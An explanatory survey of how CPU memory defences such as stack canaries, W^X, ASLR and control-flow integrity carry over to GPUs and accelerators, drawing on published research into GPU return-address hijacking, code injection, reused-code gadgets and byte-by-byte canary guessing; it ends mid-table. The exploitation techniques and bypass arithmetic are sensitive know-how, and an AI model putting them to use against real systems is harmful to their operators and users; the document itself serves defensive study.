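# CPU security defences on GPUs, ML accelerators and DPUs: stack canaries, address randomisation and hardware isolation

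## What do these defences do on a CPU, and how does a GPU differ?

Programs in C and C++ can read and write memory outside the object that a pointer should refer to. Attackers often use these out-of-bounds accesses as a first step in taking over a running program. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) cites reports from Google and Microsoft that trace about 70% of the security issues in their products to memory errors. Since the late 1990s, compiler writers, operating-system developers and chip makers have added stack canaries, non-executable data, address randomisation, control-flow integrity and shadow stacks to CPUs and their software. Each of these defences blocks one route from the bug to control of the program but leaves the bug in place. Hardware isolation limits the damage if an attacker still gets through.

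Graphics processing units (GPUs) now also run general programs, especially machine learning. CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming them, extends C and C++, and its programs have the same kinds of bug. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026), in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, tested 14 CUDA programs with automatically generated inputs and found 43 unknown bugs, 19 of them in commercial libraries. The count covers both CPU-side and GPU-side code, and some of the bugs are data races or reads of uninitialised memory. The CPU's defences may not carry over to GPUs and other accelerators, because each defence depends on something that a CPU and its operating system provide and that an accelerator may lack.

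### An overflow in one stack frame

A running function keeps its working data in a stack frame. The frame also holds the return address, the place in the caller's code where execution resumes when the function ends. Lecture slides from the University of Virginia use a function that stores eight test scores, each a four-byte integer. On a 64-bit x86 CPU its frame looks like this, leaving out padding and saved registers:

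| Part of the frame, from low addresses to high | Size | Which bytes of an over-long input land there |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer for the scores | 32 bytes | 1 to 32 |
| Canary, if the compiler adds one | 8 bytes | 33 to 40 |
| Return address | 8 bytes | 41 to 48 |

C does not check whether input fits in a buffer. If a function copies 48 bytes of input into this buffer, the last eight overwrite the return address, and when the function returns, the CPU jumps to the address they contain.

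In the classic attack, the overwritten return address points back into the buffer, which the attacker has filled with machine code. This technique, called code injection, became notorious with the Morris worm of 1988. Ten years later, *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) still described it as routine for injected code to start a command shell from a privileged program, giving the attacker that program's rights.

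### Canaries

StackGuard, a patch of fewer than 100 lines to the GCC compiler, introduced the canary. The canary is a secret value that a function puts next to its return address on entry and checks before returning. An overflow that runs upwards through the frame overwrites the canary before it reaches the return address, so the program can stop before it uses the corrupted address.

The canary check catches only sequential overflows. The University of Virginia's function lets the user edit one score at a time, but its bounds check compares the index with the buffer's size in bytes (32) instead of the number of scores (8). A user can therefore pick an index that overwrites the return address directly and leaves the canary intact.

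The canary also has to stay secret. An attacker who can read it, for instance through an uninitialised variable that still contains an old copy, can write the right value back during the overflow. The process must also end when the check fails. Cowan and colleagues ended it because an unknown amount of its state was already corrupt, but ending it also uses up one of the attacker's guesses. Some servers fork (copy themselves) for each connection, and every copy inherits the same canary, so an attacker can keep guessing the same value, crashing one copy with each wrong guess. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues, 2024) lists this weakness alongside leaks.

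Canaries slow programs down very little, which explains much of their success. Depuydt and colleagues measured slowdowns of 0.09% and 0.42% on two standard benchmark suites when the compiler protected only functions at risk, and of 2.18% and 3.21% when it protected all functions. They cite a survey that found canaries in 85% of desktop binaries. But a canary protects little besides the return address. One of the attacks in the StackGuard tests overwrote a function pointer, and the canary version stopped it only because adding the canary had shifted the stack layout.

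### Non-executable data, and the reuse of code

W^X ("write xor execute") stops the injected code from running by making each memory page writable or executable, never both. The 48 bytes still overwrite the return address, but the buffer is on a writable page, so the CPU raises a fault when it tries to execute the code there.

This requires an execute bit for each page in the page table, which the processor uses to translate a program's addresses into physical ones. Theo de Raadt (2003), the founder of the OpenBSD operating system, explained in a mailing-list post, *Re: Buffer overflow prevention*, that W^X was easy on SPARC and Alpha processors, which had the bit. On 32-bit x86, which mostly lacked it, OpenBSD had to put all code at low addresses and all data above, so that a single limit could separate them. Intel and AMD later added the bit. According to the timeline in *W^X*, on the openly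 partisan site isopenbsdsecu.re, Solaris offered a non-executable stack in January 1997 and Windows followed in August 2004. NVIDIA's GPUs also have page tables, but Guo and colleagues found that their data pages were executable and their code pages were writable.

Attackers got around W^X by reusing code already in memory. In a return-into-libc attack, the corrupted return address leads to a function in the standard C library. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Return-Oriented Programming*, did without whole functions. Return-oriented programming (ROP) uses gadgets, short runs of existing instructions that each end in a return. The attacker fills the stack with the addresses of gadgets, and each gadget's return fetches the next address, so the list works as a program. Roemer and colleagues used the C libraries of Linux on x86 and Solaris on SPARC, two very different processors, to assemble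 sets of gadgets that can carry out any computation. They conjecture that any sufficiently large body of code would provide such a set.

Roemer and colleagues note that most systems let a program change the permissions of its own pages, so an attacker can use a short stretch of reused code to make a region executable and then run ordinary injected code. W^X therefore also depends on restricting who may change page permissions, and full ROP matters most on systems where no program can change them.

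### Address randomisation

To reuse a program's existing code, an attacker needs to know its address in memory. Address-space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code, libraries, heap and stack in different places each time the program starts. *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLRS Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems* dates the first implementation to 2001 and attributes it to PaX, a project that hardened the Linux kernel.

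The design document from PaX puts numbers on the protection. Suppose that an attacker has to find N random bits. If the layout changes after every failed attempt, the chance of success within x attempts is

1 − (1 − 2^−N)^x

If the layout stays the same, as in a server that forks, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess, and the chance of success rises to x / 2^N. Libraries on 32-bit x86 had 16 random bits, so after 16,384 attempts, which a script can easily make, the chance is 22% if the layout changes each time and 25% if it stays the same. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004) describes an attack that broke into an Apache web server under PaX's ASLR in 216 seconds on average. The corresponding region on 64-bit Linux has 28 random bits, which give 4,096 times as many positions, so the attack would take about ten days at the same rate of guessing.

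Wrong guesses usually crash the program, so ASLR works best when a mechanism detects the crashes and responds. PaX recommended such a mechanism but did not include one. Leaked addresses are a bigger weakness. The ASLR that operating systems deployed shifts each library as a block, so one known address in a library reveals all the others in it.

The PaX overview document sorts attacks into three kinds: those that run new code, those that run existing code out of order, and those that run existing code in its proper order on corrupted data. W^X blocks the first kind and ASLR the second, so either defence used alone leaves the other route open. Attacks of the third kind can still get past both, and on an accelerator the corrupted data may be the weights of a neural network.

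### Control-flow integrity and shadow stacks

Control-flow integrity (CFI) restricts where a program can jump, without relying on secrets. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) describes a scheme in which a program may only follow a graph of jumps that an analysis has worked out in advance. Most jumps have a fixed target and need no check. Returns and calls through function pointers take their target from data, so a tool places a label at every legitimate destination and a check for that label before every such jump. An attacker who has corrupted a pointer can then no longer send execution into the middle of a function.

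CFI's checks are code, so CFI depends on W^X. If code pages are writable, an attacker can erase a check. Abadi and colleagues require that the labels occur nowhere else in the program's code, that the code is not writable, and that data is not executable. Their prototype slowed benchmarks by 16% on average and by 45% at worst. Later versions in production compilers slow programs far less. In *SoK*, a survey of shadow stacks, Burow, Zhang and Payer (2018) report a 2% slowdown for the LLVM compiler's version of CFI, though it protects only calls through pointers, and returns need other defences.

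The CFI graph restricts returns only loosely, because it has to permit a function to return to every place that calls it. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, a program calls a sorting function from two places, and an attacker can make the function return to either one, regardless of which made the call. In a large program, a function called from many places may have hundreds of permitted return targets.

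A shadow stack removes that choice. On each call, the program or the CPU saves a second copy of the return address in a separate region, and on return it compares the two. The indexed write that jumped over the canary changes only the ordinary copy, so the comparison fails and the program stops. This works only if the attacker cannot write to the separate region. Burow and colleagues point out that this is hard to ensure because a shadow stack changes with every call, whereas CFI's labels never change and can sit on read-only pages. Some software versions hide the region at a random address, so they again depend on a secret. Recent Intel and AMD processors reserve special pages for the shadow stack that ordinary instructions cannot write to. Linux gained support for Intel's version in ordinary programs in August 2023, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Stack cookies and RETGUARD*.

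Canaries remain useful alongside shadow stacks. When Depuydt and colleagues ran both on a large public suite of deliberately flawed programs, the shadow stack caught 1,217 overflows that canaries missed, and canaries caught 163 that the shadow stack missed. An overflow that stops short of the return address can damage a canary without changing anything the shadow stack checks. The suite contains programming errors but no real attacks, so these figures are weak evidence of how either defence would perform against a determined attacker.

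*How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (Erlingsson, 2025) cites Apple as real-world evidence. Apple has combined stack, control-flow, heap and pointer protection since 2019. Successful remote takeovers of its client software have become rarer, and the market price of such attacks has risen sharply. Price is indirect evidence, though it does reflect what attackers find hard, and Erlingsson helped to invent CFI and is arguing for its wider use. He concedes that using these protections together is still unusual.

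### Isolation between programs

The defences so far limit the harm from a program's own bugs, while isolation protects programs from each other. Virtual memory gives every process its own page table, which only the operating-system kernel may change, so a process has no address for memory that the kernel has not mapped for it. Peripheral devices can read and write host memory without going through that table, so the IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) applies a similar table to their accesses. How well this protects the host depends on how well the kernel fills in the table. Because the kernel controls both kinds of table, users who do not trust it, or the cloud company that runs it, need a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware shields the program's memory from both and can sign a statement of which code it has loaded. The user still has to trust the chip and its maker.

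### What runs on a GPU

A GPU program has a host side, which runs on the CPU, and a device side, which runs on the GPU. The host usually reserves memory on the device, copies data into it, launches one or more functions on the GPU, called GPU kernels, and copies the results back. GPU kernels are unrelated to the operating-system kernel.

Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis illustrate the model with a GPU kernel that adds two lists of n numbers. Each thread computes its index and adds one pair. The code tests whether the index is at most n instead of less than n, so one thread reads and writes one element past the end. The kernel doesn't crash, because the overrun is too small for the GPU to raise a fault. AddressSanitizer, Google's widely used checker for C and C++, also misses the error because it checks only the host's memory accesses.

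The hardware runs threads in warps, groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. The programmer arranges them in larger thread blocks, and the GPU assigns each block to one of its streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the computing. Thousands of threads can be active at once. They use several kinds of memory, of which three matter most here:

| Memory | Which threads may use it | Where it is, and how long the data last |
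|---|---|---|
| Global | All threads in all of the program's GPU kernels | Device memory, until the program frees it |
| Local | One thread | Device memory, until the GPU kernel ends |
| Shared | The threads of one block | On the chip, inside the multiprocessor |

Each thread's stack is in local memory. A GPU can therefore hold many thousands of frames like the one in the CPU example, and NVIDIA's compiler can put canaries in them. "Local" means that the memory is meant for one thread, but the data are stored in the same DRAM chips as global memory. Only address translation separates one thread's stack from another's, or from the program's global data.

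The GPU's own memory management unit handles that translation, together with the driver, the NVIDIA software on the host that controls the device. The driver loads code into device memory, maintains one page table for each running GPU program and sends the launch commands. So the GPU has the basic machinery that W^X and ASLR depend on in a CPU. But NVIDIA, through its driver and hardware, sets the policy for those page tables, rather than the operating-system kernel.

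NVIDIA also controls the compiler. CUDA code is compiled first to PTX, an intermediate language that stays stable across GPU generations, and then to SASS, the machine code of a particular generation. SASS can change a great deal between generations, as when Volta doubled the instruction length from 8 to 16 bytes in 2017. Cowan and colleagues could add canaries to every C program with a small patch because GCC was open source, but nobody outside NVIDIA can do the same to its closed libraries. The alternative is to insert instructions into the finished SASS while the program runs, as Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis did to see which parts of the code their tests had reached. This cut their testing throughput by 67%, which may be acceptable in a laboratory but would be too slow for most production systems.

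### Other accelerators, and two meanings of DPU

"ML accelerator" covers any chip that speeds up machine learning, including GPUs. Other accelerators, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, give up graphics and much of the GPU's flexibility in exchange for large circuits that multiply matrices. Designs vary a lot, so whether canaries or W^X can apply to such a chip depends first on whether its programs have a call stack and its memory has page tables.

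The abbreviation DPU refers to two very different devices. A network DPU (data processing unit) is a programmable network card with its own processors, such as NVIDIA's BlueField, that handles network and storage traffic for a server. An in-memory DPU (DRAM Processing Unit), made by the company UPMEM, is a small processor inside a memory chip that works on the data stored beside it.

### Hostile input and hostile tenants

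An attacker may control only a program's input. For example, someone might upload an image that triggers an overflow in a web service's GPU image decoder. The service's owner is honest and wants the defences to work, so canaries, W^X, ASLR, CFI and shadow stacks all make sense here. Whether the attacker can reach a given bug also depends on the host code, which may reject bad input before launching anything on the GPU. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis saw this effect when they fed generated inputs directly to individual GPU kernels from nine programs. That method raised 16 false alarms and found only 6 of the 14 real device-side bugs, while testing whole programs found all 14 with no false alarms.

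A hostile tenant, by contrast, rents time on a GPU that other customers share and supplies the GPU kernel. The tenant does not need a bug in anyone else's GPU kernel, and canaries do not help because the tenant can compile without them. Protection has to come from outside the program, through page tables the tenant cannot alter, GPU partitions, the IOMMU, or a TEE around the victim's data. These barriers also matter once hostile input succeeds, because an attacker who has hijacked a GPU kernel through a malformed image can run instructions of their choice on the device, much as a tenant can.

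## Can a memory bug in GPU code let an attacker take control?

Early experiments suggested that an attacker could take only partial control of a GPU program. In *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA*, Miele (2015) tested an NVIDIA GTX Titan Black, a Kepler-generation card. One test function copied its input into a 16-element array without checking the length. It also kept eight function pointers on its stack and hashed the input to choose which one to call. Over-long input overwrote the pointers, and every thread then called a ninth function that the program otherwise ran only for administrators. In another test, Miele got the same result on the heap by overwriting the pointer that a C++ object uses to find its methods.

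Miele tried two classic CPU attacks on a GPU, and both failed. The first was to overwrite a return address, but the GPU apparently kept it at an undocumented location away from the stack. The second was to jump to machine code in the buffer, and Miele concluded from its failure that code and data had separate address spaces. Di, Sun and Chen (2016) showed in *A Study of Overflow Vulnerabilities on GPUs* that threads could overwrite each other's heap data, even across thread blocks and GPU kernels. According to Guo and colleagues, the study's conclusions otherwise matched Miele's. On this evidence, a GPU had little need for canaries or W^X, because its design already hid return addresses and prevented data from being executed as code.

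The Mind Control attack of 2021 cast doubt on part of that account. Guo and colleagues describe it as the first attack on deep-learning frameworks through GPU memory. On two older cards, a GTX 950 and a GTX 1050, the attack could write to code pages but could not reach the return address. All these cards predate Volta, the 2017 generation in which NVIDIA replaced its instruction set. On Volta and later generations, Guo and colleagues found that an attacker could reach return addresses and run data as code.

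### Two addresses for the same stack

NVIDIA does not document how its GPUs translate local-memory addresses, so Guo and colleagues worked it out themselves. They paused test programs, copied the contents of device memory, and reconstructed the page tables with the help of NVIDIA's published driver code. They did most of this work on an RTX 3080.

In one test, 32 threads each filled a private array and printed its address. All 32 printed the same address, yet each read its own data there. The researchers conjecture that the hardware recognises such an address as local and uses the thread's number to pick the right copy. This translation keeps each thread's stack separate from the others.

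The page table had no entry for that address. It listed the same data under a different, ordinary address for each thread, and the special translation does not apply to those addresses. Each one leads to a particular thread's stack, so any thread that uses it reads or changes that stack. To confirm that both addresses led to the same memory, the researchers wrote through one and read through the other. The new value appeared only after they had accessed at least 128 bytes of other data. They attributed this delay to an old copy in the cache.

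An out-of-bounds access that starts in global memory can therefore end in the stack of any thread in the same GPU kernel. How far other out-of-bounds accesses can go depends on the instruction. NVIDIA GPUs have separate load and store instructions for each kind of memory, and generic ones that work on all three. The local-memory instructions take a 24-bit address, which covers only the thread's own local memory, while the generic ones take a 49-bit address. Guo and colleagues found these limits:

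| Where the access was meant to go | What it can reach with the instructions for that memory | What it can reach with generic instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Global memory | Global memory, and the local memory of any thread in the GPU kernel | The same, plus the block's shared memory |
| Local memory | The thread's own local memory | Global memory, any thread's local memory in the GPU kernel, and the block's shared memory |
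| Shared memory | The block's shared memory | Global memory, any thread's local memory in the GPU kernel, and the block's shared memory |

The compiler tends to use the specialised instructions for local data, so many stack overflows stay within one thread's stack. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have some details of the translation wrong, but the table does not depend on their explanation of the hardware because they observed the out-of-bounds accesses directly.

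### When the return address is on the stack

On these GPUs, the return instruction takes its target from a register. If the compiler can leave that register unchanged throughout the function, the return address never enters memory and no overflow can change it. Otherwise, the function saves the register in its stack frame on entry and reloads it before returning. Guo and colleagues saw this in recursive functions and in functions with more local variables than the registers can hold, where the compiler "spills" some registers to the stack.

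In one test, a function had a 64-byte array and a saved return address. Writing past the end of the array replaced the saved address with that of another function, and the GPU jumped to that function when the first one returned. An overflow from global memory or shared memory had a similar effect.

Hijacking GPU code gives an attacker different capabilities from hijacking CPU code. Miele pointed out that GPU code has no operating system to call, so the attacker can't start a command shell. A hijacked GPU kernel can falsify a computation or change data in device memory, but it threatens the host only if the GPU can also reach host memory.

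### No separation of code from data

Guo and colleagues tested whether data could run as code by redirecting a return, first to data in global memory and then to data on the stack. The GPU executed both, and only data in shared memory would not run.

W^X requires a page table that can block both execution of data pages and writes to code pages. NVIDIA's page-table entries have no execute bit, so the GPU does not check whether an address belongs to code before running what is there. They do have a read-only bit. According to *gp100 mmu format*, NVIDIA's documentation for the Pascal generation, setting this bit causes a fault on any write to the page. But in the page tables that Guo and colleagues recovered, the bit was not set even for code pages. When they set it while a program was running, the GPU blocked every write to the page.

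NVIDIA could make code pages read-only by changing only the driver. Preventing the GPU from executing data as code would require a new bit in the page-table entry and hardware that checks it. OpenBSD's developers faced the same lack of hardware support on 32-bit x86.

Newer GPUs do not seem to have closed this gap. Guo and colleagues got the same results on five cards from the Volta, Turing, Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations, with drivers released between July 2021 and March 2024. They did not test Hopper, the data-centre generation that introduced a new page-table format. Linux developers have described that format in patches for Nova, an open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs. The Linux kernel mailing list's *[PATCH RFC v6 12/26] nova-core*, from January 2026, defines a five-bit field of page settings that includes a read-only bit. According to a comment in the May 2026 version, the Linux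 kernel mailing list's *[PATCH v1 08/16] gpu*, this field replaces the earlier bits for privilege, read-only access, atomic operations and caching. The comment does not list execution, so Hopper and later GPUs probably have no execute bit either, though a format description is weaker evidence than a hardware test.

The driver is harder to judge, because NVIDIA could start setting the read-only bit in any release. *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) states that current hardware still lacks W^X, but it cites earlier work for this and does not report whether newer drivers set the bit.

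### Damage to neural networks

Guo and colleagues then tried the attacks on a server that classifies images for remote users. The server ran in a virtual machine on an NVIDIA A100, using NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines, as is common in the cloud. Such a server keeps the neural network's weights in device memory between requests, so a request that corrupts the weights also affects later answers to other users.

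The researchers found no overflow in the deep-learning frameworks they used, so they planted one. Their faulty function multiplies a matrix by a vector and copies part of the vector into a 64-element local array without checking that it fits. They assumed the server used this function to adapt images of the wrong size, so a user could trigger the overflow by sending a very large image. They also assumed the attacker knew how the weights were laid out in memory. ASLR was switched on but had no effect under the sharing software.

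In the code-injection attack, the image carried machine code that replaced weights with large numbers. In the code-reuse attack, a single gadget from NVIDIA's own library overwrote one weight after another, but the attacker could not choose the value it wrote. Both attacks changed only the first layer of each network. The table gives the accuracy that remained when they changed 10% or all of that layer's weights:

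| Network and test images | Before the attack | Injected code, 10% | Injected code, 100% | Reused code, 10% | Reused code, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 87.14% | 10.83% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 9.66% | 74.90% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 84.97% | 58.21% | 44.35% | 84.93% | 65.33% |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet-1K | 93.64% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 92.78% | 88.54% |

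Injected code reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer to that of random guessing by changing a tenth of one layer. Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand.

In Guo and colleagues' tests of the code-reuse attack, VGG-19's accuracy fell to 59% once half the layer had changed, and both CIFAR-10 networks performed at chance level once all of it had. They nevertheless describe accuracy as largely unaffected, and attribute this to the gadget happening to write small values close to the original weights.

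They repeated the attacks on three sizes of Flan-T5, a language model, again assuming that a bug existed. Injected code lowered all three models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to the level of guessing. The code-reuse attack cut the largest model's score from 42.0% to 35.0% and the smallest model's from 29.5% to 28.2%, though the smallest model's score was already close to guessing.

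These experiments measure the harm that a suitable bug would allow, but not how likely such a bug is, since the researchers supplied the bug. They also measured only lost accuracy, which an operator might notice. Injected code can write any value, so an attacker who understood the network could in principle make subtler changes.

### How much can reused GPU code do?

The code-reuse attack worked because NVIDIA's driver loads the same library code into device memory for every CUDA program, to handle tasks such as printing and copying memory. Attackers can reuse this code as they reuse the C library on CPUs. Guo and colleagues found 190 return instructions in it, but only 52 had an accompanying instruction that reloads the return address from the stack, which an ordinary ROP gadget needs. Seven of these 52 gadgets could corrupt memory, but together the 52 did not allow arbitrary computation.

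Gadgets are scarce partly because GPU instructions have a fixed alignment. On x86, instructions vary in length, and an attacker who jumps into the middle of one can get useful instructions that the compiler never intended. This hardly works on a GPU. Guo and colleagues found no further gadgets in NVIDIA's mathematical libraries cuBLAS and cuDNN, because code this heavily optimised almost always keeps return addresses in registers. They suggested that, since code pages are writable, the few gadgets that write to memory might be enough to create new ones.

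Roels and colleagues later found many more gadgets on a Quadro T400, a Turing card, with version 12.6 of NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit and driver 560.35.05. The library code on this system contained 380 returns, and 278 of them ended ordinary gadgets. Only 64 of the 278 were distinct, so the increase from 52 to 278 overstates how much more an attacker can do. The two teams also examined different versions of the library on different GPU generations, and Roels and colleagues note that the gadgets vary between versions.

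Their more important step was to make use of code that the earlier count had dismissed. Many stretches of code end in a return but never reload the return address from the stack, so they cannot continue a chain by themselves. Roels and colleagues call them sub-gadgets. They paired each one with an ordinary gadget that loads both return addresses in advance, adapting a method from attacks on CPUs. This also made the large libraries useful:

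| Library | Ordinary gadgets | Sub-gadgets | Distinct gadgets of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA runtime library, in every CUDA program | 278 | 8 | 72 |
| cuBLAS | 0 | 34 | 22 |
| cuDNN | 0 | 1,197 | 315 |
| Torch | 0 | 8,317 | 4,086 |
| TensorFlow | 606 | 9,295 | 4,064 |

Roels and colleagues argue that gadgets from the runtime library alone allow arbitrary computation. They used these gadgets to reproduce every type of operation in MINDOP, a small language that earlier researchers designed to measure what memory-corruption attacks can express. The library has only one gadget that adds and one that increments, but an attacker can build multiplication and subtraction from these if the chain can also branch and loop. It can branch because 104 gadgets load a new stack pointer from memory, and the stack pointer determines which gadget runs next. With arithmetic, memory access and conditional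 jumps, the set is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, given enough memory.

The attack has tight constraints. The chain has to fit in local memory, because a GPU stack pointer can only refer to local memory. About a third of the gadgets contain an instruction that makes a thread wait for the others in its warp, so the GPU kernel can deadlock if threads in the same warp follow different paths. The attacker therefore has to hijack all of them in the same way. The attacker also needs to know which CUDA version the victim runs.

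An attacker on today's GPUs would hardly need to reuse existing code, since injected code runs anyway. Roels and colleagues assumed a future GPU with W^X, and they also switched on canaries and ASLR, which they found ways around. Even if NVIDIA added an execute bit, its own library would still contain enough code for an attacker to compute anything. They think the gadgets would be difficult to remove because the functions that contain them do work that the operating-system kernel does on a CPU.

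### How much GPU code is exposed?

Gadgets are useless to an attacker who cannot first corrupt a return address or a function pointer, and much GPU code has neither in memory. The best evidence comes from Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *WARPGUARD*, which describes a control-flow integrity system for SASS and a survey of the compiled code it would have to protect. The survey sorted 125 compiled artifacts by the jumps whose targets a program determines as it runs:

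| What the compiled code contains | Artifacts |
|---|---|
| No returns and no indirect calls or jumps to protect | 86 |
| Returns only | 22 |
| Indirect calls or jumps only | 4 |
| Both | 13 |

So in 69% of the artifacts, an attacker had no control transfer to corrupt. One reason is inlining, in which the compiler copies a small function into its caller, removing both the call and the return.

That share depends heavily on the sample. In the wider corpus, 934 of the 1,343 returns came from a single NVIDIA runtime library, while 53 binaries from Triton, a compiler for machine-learning code, contained none. Counting functions rather than artifacts gives a less favourable result, since 440 of 836 functions had a return that WarpGuard would check.

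An attacker can exploit a return only if the compiler saved the return address in writable memory, the attacker's write can reach it there, and the function reloads the altered value and uses it. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats counts of returns and gadgets as a measure of attack surface, not of how exploitable the code is. A search of third-party binaries found functions that save and reload a return address, but no naturally occurring bug that let an attacker redirect one. The corpus included only 20 external binary samples, and Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a limit of the measurement, not as evidence that such bugs don't exist.

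One public bug report, about the physics data-fitting library GooFit, came fairly close to showing such an attack. Replaying the reported problem made the program abort, and WarpGuard recorded 414 unexpected return targets in one run and 690 in another. It recorded none in a matched run without the faulty component. This shows that returns can go wrong in real code, though no attacker was directing them here.

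Hijacking still works on recent software when a researcher supplies the bug. Santos-Grueiro adapted Guo and colleagues' return-address attack to an RTX 4070 laptop GPU with CUDA 13.0, and it reached the chosen code without WarpGuard's protection. An attacker can also overwrite function pointers, which does not require recursion or spilled registers. SV-Sim and DM-Sim, two public simulators of quantum circuits, keep such pointers in device memory. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately overwrote a pointer in each, the program jumped to the substituted function.

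Memory corruption is still a risk for the 86 artifacts with nothing to hijack. An out-of-bounds write in global memory can change a neural network's weights directly, though the attacker has less freedom than with injected code because the write can only change what the faulty instruction can reach.

### How common are the bugs?

Guo and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Erb, Collins and Greathouse examined 175 widely used GPU programs from 16 benchmark suites and found 13 buffer overflows in seven of them (4%). Some of the overflows closely resembled the bug that Guo and colleagues planted in their image server. The 2017 tool put canaries around each buffer and checked them periodically, so it could not detect out-of-bounds reads, or writes that jumped over a canary. The programs may well have contained more memory errors than it found.

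The cuFuzz tests by Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis also found bugs in device-side code. A remote attacker who controls a program's input might reach such bugs, but would need much more than a crash or a stray read to hijack a function's return.

There is less evidence of exploitable memory errors in deep-learning frameworks, where the planted bugs caused damage. Guo and colleagues report that earlier automated testing had found GPU kernels that crashed or computed wrong results, but no memory error that an attacker could exploit. They still expect such errors to exist, because CUDA code is so similar to C and C++. Web browsers also send untrusted data to GPUs. In 2022, researchers found an overflow that occurred while Chrome was moving data between CPU and GPU memory, and that let a malicious web page escape the browser's sandbox. An overflow found in 2023 in WebGL programs, which web pages run on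 the GPU, crashed the browser.

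## Do stack canaries work on a GPU?

Stack canaries are meant to stop the simplest of these hijacks, in which an overflow overwrites a return address saved on the stack. NVIDIA's *CUDA Features Archive* lists canaries for device code as new in CUDA 12.6. These canaries can stop such an attack, but they are off by default, leave many functions unprotected and are easier to guess than most CPU canaries.

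### Switching canaries on

Developers enable canaries with the compiler option `--device-stack-protector`. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Compiler Driver NVCC*, the manual for release 13.4, the compiler estimates how likely each function is to have an exploitable stack bug and adds a canary only where the estimated risk is high. The option can only be on or off, and no setting adds canaries to every function.

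Canaries have been difficult to add to other compilers for NVIDIA GPUs because PTX hides the stack. Lebar, in *[CUDA] Don't pass -stack-protector to NVPTX compilations*, gave this reason for an early change to the open-source compiler Clang. After the change, Clang's usual canary option protected only the host side of a CUDA program. Rust's compiler ignores its canary option for NVIDIA GPUs and prints a warning.

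NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, lays out the stack when it turns PTX into SASS, the GPU's machine code. Both ptxas and NVIDIA's linker, which can also produce SASS, have their own versions of the canary option. But many programs also include PTX, which NVIDIA's software compiles on the user's machine if the program has no SASS for that machine's GPU. The manual does not specify whether code compiled this way gets canaries.

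### How the check works

Roels and colleagues examined the canaries on the Turing card they used for their code-reuse attacks. Each canary has seven random bytes and one zero byte. CPU canaries on 64-bit Linux also have a zero byte. Depuydt and colleagues explain that text-copying functions stop at a zero byte, so an overflow through one of them cannot reproduce the canary and continue past it. GPU code mostly copies numbers, so the zero byte probably helps less on a GPU.

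A protected function first saves the registers its caller still needs, including the return address if that has to go on the stack. It then reads the canary from constant memory, which GPU code can read but not write, and stores a copy between the saved registers and the local variables. Before returning, it reads the canary from constant memory again and compares it with the copy on the stack. It restores the saved registers only after this check, so a corrupted return address is still on the stack when the check fails. The canary must be in this position to work, but *PIMROP* (2026) found it on the wrong side of the buffer on UPMEM's in-memory DPU.

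Some CPU implementations keep the original canary where an attacker can overwrite it, as *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (2019) points out. The GPU version avoids this by keeping the original in read-only memory, but it is still open to leaks. All threads appear to share one canary, since they read it from constant memory, and Guo and colleagues showed that a stray read in global memory can reach any thread's stack in the same GPU kernel. A single leaked copy would therefore let an attacker forge the canary in every thread.

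The canary also changes only when the host process starts. A machine-learning server may run for weeks, so a canary leaked during one request could still help an attacker much later.

### Small buffers have no canary

Roels and colleagues found that NVIDIA's compiler leaves out the canary when a function has no buffer larger than 40 bytes. They overwrote the return address in one of these supposedly low-risk functions and took control of the GPU kernel, with the canary option switched on. CPU compilers use broader rules:

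| Compiler and setting | Which functions get a canary |
|---|---|
| GCC and Clang, basic | Those with a character array of at least 8 bytes |
| GCC and Clang, strong | Those with any local array, and some others, such as those that pass on the address of a local variable |
| GCC and Clang, all | Every function |
| NVIDIA, device code | Only functions the compiler considers high-risk, and none without a buffer larger than 40 bytes |

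Forty bytes can hold ten 32-bit numbers, or a 3 × 3 matrix of them. The eight test scores in the University of Virginia's example take up 32 bytes, so the same function on a GPU would have no canary. GCC's basic setting would not add one either, because the scores are integers, not characters, but its strong setting would.

The bug that Guo and colleagues planted in their image server overflows a 64-element array. Whatever the type of its elements, the array is larger than the 40-byte threshold, so the compiler could have given that function a canary. The overflow would then have had to cross the canary to reach the return address, and an attacker would have needed to know or guess the canary's value.

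### Guessing the canary

A CPU program normally ends when a canary check fails. Roels and colleagues found that a failed check in a GPU kernel ends that kernel but leaves the host process running. The next kernel the host launches has the same canary, so an attacker can try again.

The canary's seven random bytes have 2^56 possible values, about 72 million billion, so an attacker who has to guess them all at once has almost no chance. But an attacker who controls exactly where the overflow stops can overwrite and guess one byte at a time. The GPU kernel fails if the guess is wrong and the function returns normally if it is right, so the attacker knows when to move on to the next byte. Each byte takes at most 256 tries, so all seven take at most 7 × 256 = 1,792, or about 900 on average.

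This calculation by Roels and colleagues assumes that the attacker can write one byte at a time. Many GPU programs work with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, and an overflow that can only write whole numbers changes two or four bytes of the canary at once. The same arithmetic then gives larger totals, shown here with the time they would take at an assumed 100 attempts per second:

| Bytes guessed together | Most attempts needed | Time at 100 attempts per second |
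|---|---|---|
| One | 7 × 256 = 1,792 | 18 seconds |
| Two | 3 × 65,536 + 256 = 196,864 | 33 minutes |
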